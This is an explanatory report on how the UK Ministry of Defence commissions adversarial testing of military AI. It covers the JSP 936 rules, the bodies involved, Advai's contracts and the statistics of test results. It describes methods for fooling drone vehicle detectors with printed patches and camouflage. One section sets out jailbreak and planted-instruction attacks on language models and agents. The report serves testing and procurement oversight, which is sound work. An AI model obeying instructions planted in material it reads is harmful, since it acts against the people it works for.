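# Commercial adversarial testing of military AI in the United Kingdom and allied countries

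## What UK defence requires of its AI, and who is responsible for testing it

In commercial adversarial testing of military AI, an armed force pays a private company to attack an AI system it owns or may buy, to learn how the system fails before an enemy does. Most of these companies are small specialists. In the United Kingdom their customer is the Ministry of Defence (MOD). Since November 2024 the MOD has had a detailed policy on the testing its AI needs, but it has not given any single organisation the job of doing that testing, which accounts for part of the demand for outside firms.

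A printed pattern fixed to a van may stop a drone that searches for vehicles from recognising it. A person would still see a van, but the drone's computer vision model, software that has learned from labelled images to pick out objects, may label it a tree or detect nothing at all. David Sully, chief executive of the UK company Advai, gives this example in *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study published by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), an MOD funding body, about work it had paid for. Sully said only that a drone "might" make this mistake, and gave no test figures. Advai sells this kind of work and DASA funded it, so neither is a neutral source. However, concern about the danger is not limited to vendors. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com, covers a study of physical-world threats to AI vision in drones. The researchers argue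 that such systems may need stronger examination.

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system, by altering its inputs or by other means, to find out what makes it fail. A red team is a group that plays the attacker on behalf of the system's owner. According to Sully, Advai can design its patterns on a "white-box" basis, with full access to the model's workings, or on a "black-box" basis, without it. Black-box patterns are more worrying for soldiers because an enemy will seldom have a copy of the model.

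Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs are degraded, unusual or hostile, and some of these are harder to withstand than others. OECD's *Advai*, a catalogue entry that gives the company's own account of its tools, distinguishes natural weaknesses, which appear under camera noise, odd lighting or rotation, from adversarial ones. An attacker looks for a change that the particular model cannot handle, so a model that works in fog and glare may still fail when an attacker adds a sticker to the scene.

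In official documents, an operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. For the drone, these might be daylight, a certain height and a certain type of terrain. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence a system deserves. It refers readers to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Adversarial testing supplies one kind of evidence for that argument but cannot replace it, because a commander cannot judge from a list of successful attacks whether the system is good enough for the job.

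### The bodies a system meets

The Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy that AI in defence has no single overall owner. Testing has no single overall owner either.

DASA funded early-stage ideas from outside suppliers. Its role in testing was to pay for the tools, and from 2020 it backed Advai's work on ways to attack and defend vision and language models. In July 2025 the MOD launched UK Defence Innovation (UKDI). According to *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), by the trade association techUK, UKDI combines DASA with three other innovation bodies and has a ring-fenced £400 million a year. DASA's *Apply For Funding* (2019), the page that used to guide its applicants, now sends them to UKDI. What UKDI pays for depends on the calls it opens, and in early December 2026 its *Live funding opportunities* listed two open themed competitions, one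 on electro-optic sensing and one on detecting toxic gases.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) comes closest to being a state test house. It has around 4,800 staff, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026). Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes work with 13 suppliers and the Army Trials Unit to try out counter-drone equipment with light infantry in Germany and Poland in summer 2025. The government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes another trial, in which Dstl and an Army bomb-disposal regiment laid out dozens of replica mines and munitions over several weeks to see whether operators could find them with AI and small drones. Trials like these establish whether equipment works in the field. To study how it can be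 fooled, Dstl has also hired Advai, whose second round of work on adversarial patterns was for Dstl directly.

The MOD intends to turn Dstl into a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation that concentrates on work only government can do, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*. In September 2025 the minister Luke Pollard said the department had not yet decided how to set up the new body (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025).

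The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) writes much of the guidance. It manages the MOD's directive on AI with the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team, and gives project teams technical advice. It has also produced an AI Assurance Framework. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the framework as a set of working materials made up of a template for documenting each model, a process for assessing risk and guidance on the questions to ask. DAIC also developed the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models, with Advai and announced it in *Launching the AI Model Arena*.

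The front-line commands (the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command) provide troops and land for trials, and must monitor how a system performs once they have it. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's main buyer of equipment, can use its contracts to demand evidence from suppliers, but it is unclear how regularly it does so for AI. CSIS recommends that DE&S write an evidence requirement into every contract on the MOD's three-month fast lane for software and AI, which opened in April 2026, so such requirements are probably not yet routine.

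### What JSP 936 demands

The main rules for all these bodies are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. It is a Joint Service Publication, a type of document that sets policy across the department. The directive covers uses as different as target recognition and language models for human resources, but excludes low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that a team ought to apply as far as it can.

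Some of the testing rules concern data. Developers use training data to build a model and test data to judge when they have trained it enough. Because they have used the test data to guide their tuning, a good score on it is weak evidence that the model works. A third set, verification data, is kept back so that other people can check the result.

| What a project team has to do | Force in JSP 936 |
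|---|---|
| Give each use of AI an overall risk rating, on a five-level scale | Must |
| Produce separate training, test and verification data | Must |
| Collect the verification data separately, with cases inside, on and beyond the edge of the design domain | Should, where possible |
| Have a separate team verify the model | Neither: it appears only in the definition of verification data |
| Demonstrate the AI across its design domain, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | Must |
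| Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the design domain | Must |
| Test existing and new behaviour after each update | Must |
| Identify and test the "military delta" when buying a civil robotic or autonomous system | Must |
| Analyse how an adversary could interfere with the AI's performance | Must |
| Commission an adversarial test or a red team | Not named |

The purpose of verification data is independent checking, yet the ministry mentions the separate team that does this only in passing and does not say how separate it must be. A second group inside the supplier's own office would seem to qualify. Third-party assurance, by an organisation that neither built the system nor will use it, is a stricter standard than the text sets.

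A system's risk rating, which can be minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, determines who approves it. Minor and moderate cases stay within the command or organisation concerned. Major cases go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee, while severe and critical cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams should base the rating on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. One weakness is that a team that trusts its safeguards can give its system a low rating, and so need only a junior approver, before anyone has tried to break those safeguards.

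The rating also doesn't specify how much testing a team must do. The Ministry of Defence says only that confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much people rely on it. CSIS recommends that DAIC publish a minimum standard of assurance for each of the five levels, so that suppliers and testing firms know what they have to meet. Without these standards, two teams with equally risky systems could do very different amounts of testing and both believe they had complied.

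The rule on updates may be the most expensive. A model retrained on new data can get worse at tasks it used to do well, a fault engineers call catastrophic forgetting, so a team has to repeat earlier tests as well as add new ones. The Army also wants to retrain models quickly. Dstl worked with soldiers to build a vision system called ANVIL, part of a kit that can be adapted to new targets and changed conditions within 24 hours. Dstl presents that speed as the benefit and does not describe the tests that follow retraining. If every change needs a full round of tests, the kit can be updated within 24 hours only if those tests are largely automatic.

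The ministry uses "military delta" to mean the difference between the conditions a civil product was designed for and those of military use. Suppose the Army buys a drone built to inspect crops. The supplier may have excellent results from farms, in good weather, with nobody trying to deceive the camera. The Army must work out what changes in war, test how far performance drops and identify the added risks. The ministry singles out malign action by an adversary as a difference to note. This rule is in the directive's section on robotic and autonomous systems, so a planning tool built on a commercial language model falls under the general testing rules.

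The directive comes close to requiring adversarial testing, though it uses neither that phrase nor "red team". Security analyses must cover the possibility that a misleading input induces a wrong output. Assurance must cover behaviour outside the design domain wherever the system is reasonably likely to leave it, and the ministry adds that in defence an adversary may cause this. Teams must also demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the domain. It is hard to see how a team could meet these last two requirements for a front-line system without attacking it or having someone else do so.

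A determined team could still avoid adversarial testing. Analysis can be done at a desk, and a supplier might argue that a van in daylight at normal range is within the design domain, whatever is stuck to its side. Tests in fog, at dusk and from extreme angles would then satisfy the wording on edge cases without covering the attack. The most natural reading of JSP 936 is that it implies adversarial testing for systems an enemy can reach, but leaves the method and amount to the project.

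The ministry also accepts that some AI will be unable to meet some compulsory requirements, and it allows teams to tailor them if they assess and manage the extra risk. Older systems should comply as far as possible. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

The ministry promised to review the text at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to have still been the latest in early December. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website made with Dstl, lists Part 2, the guidance volume, as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the general public. Suppliers without a contact in the MOD have to rely on the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which DAIC published in early 2026. Whittaker explains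 in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the handbook offers templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits, and treats assurance as a cycle that continues after deployment.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Under JSP 936, each major Ministry of Defence (MOD) organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). According to the MOD, 17 organisations had nominated one by October 2025, including the four commands, DE&S, Dstl and the state-owned steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The RAISO makes sure that the organisation has processes for governing AI, that staff are trained and that serious risks are escalated. The organisation must also provide an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. When a British force uses AI from abroad, its RAISO or their delegates must be satisfied that the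 AI meets UK policy.

The ministry says RAISOs are not "developers, testers, or certifiers" and are not responsible for assuring individual systems. Most risks stay with the Senior Responsible Owner, the official who runs the project. A RAISO can therefore ask whether a project has evidence of robustness, but somebody else has to produce it. In its 2025 report, which draws on the organisations' own statements, the ministry calls the whole effort "formative". The report is good evidence of who holds which post, but it contains very little information about how many systems anyone has tested or the results.

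That leaves the project team, which may have no one able to attack a vision model. Under JSP 936, AI from an outside supplier must earn the same confidence as AI made in-house. Where the supplier's evidence falls short, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) warns that teams "may have to stand up additional assurance capabilities". Teams whose staff lack the competence "must" get outside support, with the aim of building up the MOD's own skills, which the ministry admits are short. When they write the contract, teams should also consider access to models and data, and restrictions from foreign export controls. The directive creates a lot of testing work but no body to do it, and in places it points teams towards commercial providers.

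The work of testing military AI is about to grow, because in June 2026 the government set up the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) to get AI to the front line faster. The taskforce reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff and, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear from that wording whether those controls include the testing rules. The taskforce is now leading efforts to bring AI into service, and on 2 December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced a contract for Arondite to help the taskforce integrate AI across MOD systems.

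The Ministry of Defence's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026) sets out defence leaders' wider plans. Most of its many actions concern adoption (tools, training, data and faster buying), but one concerns assurance. The MOD will work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That would be the nearest thing yet to a central tester, but the MOD has committed only to "explore" it.

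## What an adversarial testing firm does, and how a buyer can check its results

JSP 936 leaves each project to decide how to attack its own system, so a team that hires a testing firm is buying a method as well as a result. An object detector, for example, is a vision model that draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. To test one, the firm and the project team first agree on the conditions and the threat. The firm then measures the detector on ordinary images, searches for inputs that make it fail, and tries those inputs again in realistic conditions. It reports where the detector stops being reliable, and retests the model once the developer has repaired it.

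### Agreeing the threat and taking a baseline

For a vehicle detector on a drone, the operational design domain might be daylight, a height of 40 to 100 metres and open farmland. The firm and the buyer agree separately on the threat, which covers what the enemy wants, knows and can alter. Hiding a lorry is a different task from making the drone report tanks in an empty field, and a detector may withstand one but not the other. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on aerial car detectors, assumes an attacker who wants the detector to miss their own car. The attacker may fix one printed patch to the car's roof, must design it from images collected beforehand and cannot touch anything else in the scene. A firm that doesn't define the threat can get almost any result it wants, because a detector that withstands a roof patch may still fail when the tester can change every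 pixel.

The firm next measures clean performance, which is how well the detector works when it is not under attack. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported vehicles that are real. Both depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports a vehicle, so the firm should set that threshold before testing and leave it unchanged.

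The baseline also needs a control, such as a patch of random colours, because anything stuck to a roof hides part of the vehicle, and that alone may confuse a detector. Without one, a client can't tell how much of the effect came from the adversarial pattern. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patches onto overhead photographs of cars. Average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms, fell from 56% to 6% with the designed patch and to 20% with a patch of random colours, so on this measure most of the drop came from covering the roof. The pattern mattered much more for the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the designed patch and 29% with the random one, and Woo and Lee credit the pattern with the main effect.

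### The search, and what the tester knows

In its general form, the search looks for the permitted change to an input that most increases the model's error:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in Δ

Here x is the image, f is the model, y is the right answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change is δ, and Δ is the set of changes that the threat agreement allows. Developers train a model by adjusting it until the loss is low, whereas a tester keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input until the loss is high. In a company blog post, *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities*, Carruthers (2024) describes Advai's main method in similar terms, as optimisation to find weaknesses a person could not detect.

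With white-box access, the tester can calculate how each pixel affects the loss and so knows how to change the image at each step. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and must either try many inputs or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues measured a case in between, where the attacker has the public model that the defender started from but doesn't know how the defender retrained it. On digital images, this attack reduced the retrained detector's average confidence in the cars from 0.96 to 0.36, while attackers with full knowledge reduced it to 0.14.

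An attack designed against one AI model may work well on a second and rarely on a third. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed roof decals against two models and tested them in simulation on others. The decals succeeded 77.5% of the time on average against one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, but only 1.7% of the time against another. A firm that tests a stand-in for the real model may therefore find no weakness even when the real model has one.

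For equipment that can fall into enemy hands, it is safer to plan on the white-box result, which assumes the attacker has the model, than on the black-box result. An enemy will seldom have the model, but may recover it from a drone that comes down behind enemy lines. British forces train to exploit this kind of capture. *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* (Carruthers, 2024) describes an Army-organised cyber exercise in which teams analysed AI models from a captured enemy laptop and worked out how to defeat them, with Advai as examiner. The gap between the white-box and black-box results shows how much a system's protection depends on keeping the model secret.

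### From a filter to a printed pattern

At the same exercise, Captain Abbygayle Kirtley demonstrated Advai's technique live. She set up a model to recognise members of the audience, then laid a computed filter over the image so that the model no longer recognised them. Carruthers writes that the filter was invisible to the human eye. The attack was purely digital, so an enemy could repeat it only by getting into the camera's video feed.

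An enemy without access to the camera feed has to change the scene, usually by printing something. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. At long range the camera blurs fine detail, sunlight and shade shift the colours, and a slanting view squashes the pattern. The vehicle also moves, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. Testers therefore search for a pattern that raises the model's average loss over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, which makes it more reliable across conditions but weaker in any single view. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a printable pattern to one simulated image at a time, it beat the model on all 24 images they tried, while a single printable decal for every vehicle succeeded on about 42% of the same images.

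Advai researched printed patterns of this kind for DASA and Dstl. In April 2025, when the second phase of the work was nearly finished, David Sully said that Advai could make its patterns resemble existing ones so that people would not notice them. Soldiers could benefit from such patterns, but they would also have trouble finding and removing an enemy's. Inconspicuous patterns are also hard to make effective. In one matched comparison by Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1% once a decal had to be printable, smooth and close to an ordinary design.

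DASA's promotional case study includes no success rates, distances or detector names to compare with these figures. It is good evidence that Advai did the work and that Dstl wanted more of it, but it doesn't show how often the patterns succeed.

### What happens on real vehicles

The only public measurements come from academic studies, which disagree considerably. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known field trial on aerial detectors. The researchers put poster-sized patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor window and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's score fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Both extremes came from the same white car, filmed in shade on a side street and in sun in a car park. Strips laid around the car worked better than a roof patch in digital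 tests but worse in the field, so a firm that ran only digital tests would have warned its client about the less effective attack.

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a whole Peugeot 307 in patterned film. They took 394 photographs of the car, plain and wrapped, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They also had results from simulation and a scale model. The table gives the share of vehicles that three detectors missed, first plain and then camouflaged.

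| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

In simulation, the camouflage appeared highly effective against all three detectors. On the real car, it did moderate harm to the oldest detector and little to the others. Two other detectors' miss rates fell slightly after the car was wrapped, by 1.4 and 3.2 points. The camouflage is unlikely to have helped them, so the cause was probably changes in light and camera position between the two sets of photographs, which were taken a week apart. Differences of about three points in this experiment may therefore be noise, including the 2.5-point rise in RT-DETR's miss rate.

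The scale model was a poor guide. It suggested that RT-DETR would miss nearly two thirds of camouflaged cars, and that YOLOv5 would detect cars better with the camouflage than without it. Much of the research relies on scale models. The physical trials in *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 toy car. Those in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) used a 1:18 model, with success rates from 66% to 73% depending on the type of detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a physical success rate of 100%, but with few samples and a projector in near-darkness. A buyer who reads "physically tested" in a proposal should ask what object was tested and who controlled the lighting.

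A printed patch can work better than a digital one. Wang and colleagues stuck a patch on a real car roof, and the average confidence of an unprotected detector fell from 0.83 to 0.01, lower than the same kind of patch had achieved digitally. But in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches that cut a detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 on screen left it at 0.88 once printed. One likely explanation is how closely the design conditions matched the real test. Wang and colleagues designed their patch on images from the street where they used it. Di and colleagues designed a pattern for one car and against one detector, YOLOv3, then stretched it over a different car and tested it on other detectors. Physical results can't be calculated by applying a fixed reduction to digital ones, so testers have to photograph the printed attack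 outdoors.

The view from the air matters most for a drone, but it is also the view with the least evidence. Di and colleagues took only 26 aerial photographs. Various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone, which suggests that detectors are less reliable from above, but Di and colleagues give no miss rate for that view.

### Reporting the limits, then testing the repair

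A single success rate leaves out most of what a commander needs to know. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "operational envelope" for the range of viewing conditions in which a given patch works. Yuan and Zhang printed patches, attached them to objects, photographed them from many positions and ran the photographs through an image classifier (a model that names the main object in a picture). The patches succeeded 45% of the time overall, and 63% of the time from less than a metre away and nearly face on. From the same distance but more than 45 degrees to the side, the success rate was 0.19%, although the usual shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto an image had predicted about 60%. Beyond three metres, the success rate was 20% to 25%.

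Distance also helped the defender in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where a detector's precision under attack recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. Camera movement may help as well. In *ALLUDE* (2026), one simulated camouflage defeated a detector completely in nine kinds of weather, but neither it nor any of the published patterns tested alongside it escaped detection across the views from a moving camera.

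It is therefore useful for a firm to deliver a grid of results for each combination of test conditions. The simulated tests in *R-PGA* covered six weather conditions, four distances and ten camera angles, or 240 combinations. A firm can use such a grid to give the Army findings it can act on, for example that the detector is unreliable against marked vehicles when the drone is directly overhead in shade, but still works when the drone views them at a slant.

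The developer then repairs the model, often by retraining it, and the firm tests again. A retest needs the old attack, a new attack that takes the repair into account, and another check of clean performance, including in conditions that nobody thought were part of the problem. Wang and colleagues built a repaired detector by training it on pictures with the background blacked out and random patches on the cars. Against the printed patch, its average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a detector given only ordinary retraining. In the digital tests, it scored 0.73 against the old patch and 0.62 against a new patch designed to beat it. The repair also reduced performance on plain toy cars blurred by motion, where the repaired detector's confidence was 0.65 and the other detector's was 0.95.

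### Language models and agents

Testing a language model also starts with an agreement about the threat, but the possible attacks are harder to limit than they are with a roof patch. People can phrase a request in countless ways, so testers work through families of attack, such as rewording a forbidden question, spreading it over a long conversation or hiding an instruction in a document that the model has to summarise. Failure is also harder to judge. Anyone can see from a picture that a detector missed a lorry, but somebody has to decide whether an answer gave away too much. Firms often use another language model to judge the answers, and its mistakes affect the score. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so one refusal proves little and the tester has to report how often the attack works.

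An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read email, run code or move files. The tester scores the agent's actions, regardless of how the agent describes them. In a common attack, the tester plants an instruction in material the agent will read while working, then checks whether the agent obeys it. Because a successful attack has real effects, the firm needs a working copy of the surrounding software, sealed off from live systems. One trial may take hours, so a firm can usually run far fewer trials than when testing with photographs.

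### Reading the numbers

Suppose a firm photographs 200 vehicles, each once plain and once carrying a pattern meant to hide it from a detector. The detector finds 184 of the plain vehicles, a recall of 92%. With the pattern, it finds 122 of those 184 and none of the 16 it had missed, so recall falls to 122 out of 200, or 61%. The attack's success rate is calculated from only the 184 vehicles the detector found without the pattern, because the other 16 were already missed. The attack hid 62 of the 184, a success rate of 34%.

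All of these figures are correct, and it is also correct that misses rose almost fivefold, from 16 to 78. A firm selling tests may prefer the fivefold figure, while the detector's maker may prefer to say that it still finds three vehicles in five, so the buyer should ask for the four raw counts. A control would show how much of the 34-point drop is due to the pattern itself. If a plain grey panel of the same size hides 18 of the 184 vehicles, then about 10 points come from covering the vehicle and only 24 from the pattern.

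With a sample of 200, the standard error of the 61% recall is the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 200, or about 3.4 points. Roughly twice that gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 7 points, so the true recall under attack is probably between 54% and 68%. This holds only if the 200 cases are independent. Du and colleagues recorded 5,783 frames of patched cars, but they had three cars and filmed at 25 frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. Putting 5,783 into the formula would give a margin of about one point, which is far too narrow.

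If the developer repairs the model and the firm then makes 300 independent attempts without success, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 unsuccessful attempts would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit, so claiming a failure rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

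The inference is sound for weather, but not for an enemy who looks for the worst case. If one in every 200 combinations of pattern, angle and light defeats the detector, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. An enemy who finds a combination that works, by studying a captured drone or noticing which vehicles survive, will use it on every vehicle they can, and the detector's failure rate on those vehicles will then be close to 100%.

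The 300 trials also don't measure how the system performs against attacks the firm did not try. Wang and colleagues' repaired detector had an average confidence of 0.62 against the purpose-built patch. A less persistent tester would have stopped there and passed the repair, but they tried five variations on the attack. The best one lowered average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual reporting threshold of 0.50. The change that made the difference was the starting point of the search.

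### What the buyer should ask for

A result means little without the attack budget: how large the pattern could be, how many times the testers could query the model, how much computing they used and how many days they spent. Carruthers writes that Advai's researchers have "never once failed to find an exploitable weakness". This is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible, and if it is true, a client learns almost nothing from hearing that the firm broke the model. The client can tell a strong model from a weak one by how much effort the break took. If testers find no weakness in two days, they may simply have needed more time.

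A test report should state the tester's level of access beside every number, in more detail than "white-box" or "black-box". It should say whether the tester had the fielded model, an earlier version or a public relative of it, and whether the tester knew about any defences. If a supplier refuses to hand over a model to protect its intellectual property, as some may, the report should state that the worst case is untested.

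The buyer needs to know who chose the test images, how many separate vehicles and places they show, and whether the firm designed its attack on the same images it used for scoring. It is safest for the project team to hold back a set of its own, much as JSP 936 already intends with verification data. The firm should hand over the failures and controls as well as the successes.

Finally, somebody else should be able to repeat the test, which requires the code, the settings, the exact version of the model and the random starting points. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same search from three starting points, and the success rate against one model ranged from 12.7% to 17.2%. A firm that ran it only once could have reported either figure in good faith. The MOD will have to guard this material closely, because anyone who obtained code that reliably blinds a British drone could use it to hide from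 one. It should also keep the printed panels from the physical test, since reprinting the same file may produce different colours.

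## How the Ministry of Defence contracts testing firms

The MOD has to write those terms into a contract, but it has no standard way of buying these tests. CSIS recommends a separate commercial route for assurance, through which the MOD could hire accredited outsiders to test a system independently of its developer. For now, adversarial testing firms reach the MOD through routes meant for other purposes, including research funding, a Home Office unit and contracts for technical support. Advai has used all of these since 2020, so its contracts are a good guide to what each route pays for.

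### Research contracts

DASA funded Advai first. Its awards were contracts, not grants, and any supplier could bid. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* (2023), which covers the 2022–23 financial year, lists two contracts with Advai, one of £296,415 for a "one shot" attack on computer vision and one of £314,434 for physical patches. Both came from the Rapid Impact funding stream, which made 38 awards that year, worth £45,600 to £399,616 each. Small firms and universities won all 38, and only Advai's two have titles about attacking AI.

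The government's contract register shows that Advai's first contract ran from September 2022 to September 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2022) and its second from January to December 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). Bidding for both closed on 27 April 2022, so Advai waited more than four months for the first to start and almost nine for the second. A company with few staff and no other customers might not survive that long.

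Small firms also risk having no follow-on contract when their research ends. Each contract bought about a year of work, and neither register entry shows a commitment to buy anything afterwards. Advai avoided this through a second phase of its pattern work, for Dstl. DASA does not give the value of that phase or say whether Advai had to compete for it.

A firm that bids directly to Dstl normally goes through a tender. Dstl (2026) says it first checks whether suppliers meet its selection criteria, then invites those that do to bid, and scores the bids against criteria fixed in advance, taking some account of social value. It directs suppliers to the Defence Sourcing Portal for opportunities worth over £10,000 and to Contracts Finder for contracts worth over £12,000. Dstl also states in its notices when small companies can bid together, which helps a firm that can attack a model but has no range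 for flying drones.

Dstl can also award contracts without competition. In August 2022 it gave City, University of London a £149,717 contract by "single tender action", which means that no other supplier could bid. According to Contracts Finder (2022), the work was to study whether explainability methods, which estimate which parts of an image lead a model to its answer, could expose weaknesses in machine vision. If these methods show that a detector recognises lorries mostly by their wheels, for example, an attacker could try to hide a lorry by covering its wheels. Dstl wanted the research for the experimentation hub it was leading as DAIC's scientific arm. The contract ran for a year from September 2022.

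Advai and City were both developing methods. As far as the titles and descriptions show, neither was asked to test a particular system that the forces were about to use.

### Through the Home Office

The Royal Navy worked with Advai to compare AI models from several suppliers. They did this through the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that helps public bodies with data problems. According to the Defence AI Centre, this was the first time the MOD had run independent tests of rival models side by side.

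A customer can bring ACE a problem without a finished specification. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Proving the value of the Royal Navy's AI roadmap* describes another naval project that began this way. The Navy had identified six priority areas for AI, and ACE investigated two of them: predicting when equipment will need maintenance and countering drones. This arrangement suits a command with no AI buyers of its own, but it makes spending harder for outsiders to trace. Because the Navy reaches the supplier through ACE, a Home Office unit, a search for MOD contracts may miss the work. Advai's fee for the model comparisons does not appear to be public.

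The comparisons led to work for DAIC, which built its AI Model Arena on them.

### The December 2025 award

DAIC also held an open competition, in which Advai won a much broader job. The Ministry of Defence's *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), published that July, gave suppliers advance notice of the work. DAIC mainly wanted "client-side" support, meaning people who work on the buyer's side to help it direct its programmes and judge what suppliers offer. It split the work into five lots, each with a single two-year contract and an optional third year.

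Bidders had to join the government's purchasing system for AI, an online list of approved suppliers. Joining was free, took up to ten working days and was open to any number of firms. The MOD encouraged small companies to bid, alone or in consortia. It limited each supplier to bidding for two lots so that firms would concentrate on what they knew best.

| Lot | Winner | What DAIC wanted |
|---|---|---|
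| AI Data & Technology | Capgemini | Leadership and advice on the technology and data that AI depends on |
| AI Assurance | Deloitte | Leadership and advice on common assurance processes, tools and risk frameworks |
| Generative AI | Applied Data Science Partners | Leadership and advice on using generative AI, mainly language models |
| Battlespace Advantage | Rowden Technologies | Leadership and advice on AI in planning, mission and combat systems |
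| Data Science | Advai | A team to build and evaluate early AI tools, and to examine AI from elsewhere |

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), an award notice dated 16 December, lists the winners. The ministry received 49 tenders. If each was a bid for a single lot, at least 25 firms took part, with almost ten bids per contract. Registration kept few small firms out, but 44 of the 49 tenders failed, and a losing bid costs a company of ten people far more, relative to its size, than it costs Deloitte.

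The notice gives a value of £17.5 million, the same figure as in July, when the MOD explained that it was the combined spending limit for all five lots. The winners may receive less, because the MOD orders a first package of work from each and can add more until it reaches the limit. Nothing in either notice suggests that the total is split evenly, but an even split would allow £3.5 million per lot, nearly six times the combined value of Advai's two DASA contracts.

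The AI Assurance lot, held by Deloitte, pays for a theme lead to shape the assurance programme and technical leads to advise on it. It does not require Deloitte to attack a model. The programme is meant to "cohere and centralise" assurance across defence, and to spread methods that until now have stayed in science and innovation bodies. This involves getting a dozen or more organisations to adopt the same process, which is ordinary work for a large consultancy.

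Advai's lot is probably the closest of the five to adversarial testing. Its team may examine AI from other suppliers and develop the measures DAIC uses to judge prototypes. The team is also meant to build early working versions of user-facing tools and to train government staff, particularly graduates. DASA's case study gives Advai's motto as "We don't make AI - we break it", but under this contract the company may both make AI and test it. Advai's checks on its own prototypes cannot count as third-party assurance.

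The MOD has a consultancy guiding its assurance policy and a specialist doing much of the hands-on evaluation. The award doesn't show that large firms are displacing small ones. The MOD answered "No" when the form asked whether the contractor was a small or medium-sized firm, but that answer covers all five winners, and other official entries class Advai, Rowden and Applied Data Science Partners as small or medium-sized. Deloitte's position may matter more in the long run than its share of the money, because helping to write the common process gives it a say in how much attack a system must withstand.

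The MOD did not publish the names of the losing bidders, so outsiders cannot tell whether Advai bid for the assurance lot and lost, or never bid. The notice also does not show whether Deloitte uses specialist subcontractors, which could include Advai. The MOD listed price as the only criterion for choosing its assurance adviser, but that entry may be a placeholder. On the same form, the MOD gave the number of an earlier notice as "2010/S 123-123456", which is plainly a placeholder.

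### The £180 million framework

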